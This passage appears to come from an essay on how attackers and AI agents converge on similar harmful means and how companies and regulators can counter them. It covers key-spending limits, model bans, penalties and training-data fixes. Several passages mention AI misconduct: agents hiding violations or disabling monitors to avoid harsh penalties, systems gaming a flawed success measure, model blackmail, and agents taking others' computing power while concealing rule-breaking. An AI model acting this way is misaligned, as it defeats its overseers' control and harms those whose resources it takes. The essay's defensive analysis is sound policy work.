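If actors behave alike because of their environment, defenders can change costs, suppliers or policing without knowing anyone's goals. An AI company that limits how much can be spent with a stolen key makes attacks harder for spies, extortionists and hacktivists alike. Anthropic advises customers to guard AI keys as carefully as their most important passwords. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for ransomware and mass data theft as they arrive. They also report that a verification programme lets legitimate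 defenders keep using the models for work that could otherwise look suspicious.

Attackers can respond by changing suppliers, as customers of residential proxies apparently did. Cybersecurity Dive describes a Chinese espionage group that used one tool to switch between Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that actors may use different models at different stages of an operation. A ban by one company may therefore achieve little unless others act too, and no company can ban a group from a model the group runs on its own or stolen machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests looking for the network traffic of account-pooling services, which many attackers share.

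Pierucci and colleagues want to govern AI agents in a similar way. Their proposed "governance graph" would set out who can act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how to record and review the evidence. They aim to make following the rules an agent's best choice even if its training has failed to give it good values.

To deter an agent, a penalty must be large enough and must take away something the agent wants. Suppose an agent gains 10 units by breaking a rule, keeps them even if caught, and is caught 20% of the time. The penalty must then exceed 50 units to make the violation unprofitable on average. A fine would mean little to someone like BrickerBot's author, who had no apparent income from the project. Losing access to computing power would matter to almost any AI agent, so convergent means are also useful for a regulator to control. But a severe penalty also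 gives an agent more reason to hide its violations or disable the monitor.

The remedy is different when AI systems share a final aim. If several companies train their systems to maximise the same flawed measure of success, closing one harmful route may only lead the systems to find another, so the companies would have to change the measure. Changing aims is easier with AI than with people, because companies can retrain their systems, while police can't make a gang stop wanting money.

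If copying causes the convergence, developers can start with the common source. They can remove harmful examples from training data or add better ones, as Anthropic did to reduce blackmail. Correcting one base model could improve every later version built on it. Timing matters more with attack software, because once people have downloaded a program such as PentAGI, its developers cannot recall it, just as no one could recall Mirai's source code.

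When selection makes AI systems converge on harmful means, prevention has to change which systems succeed. A buyer who chooses the AI agent that completes the most tasks, without checking how, may reward one that takes other people's resources. That agent loses its advantage only if buyers also count stolen computing power and hidden rule-breaking as failures, and check well enough to detect them.
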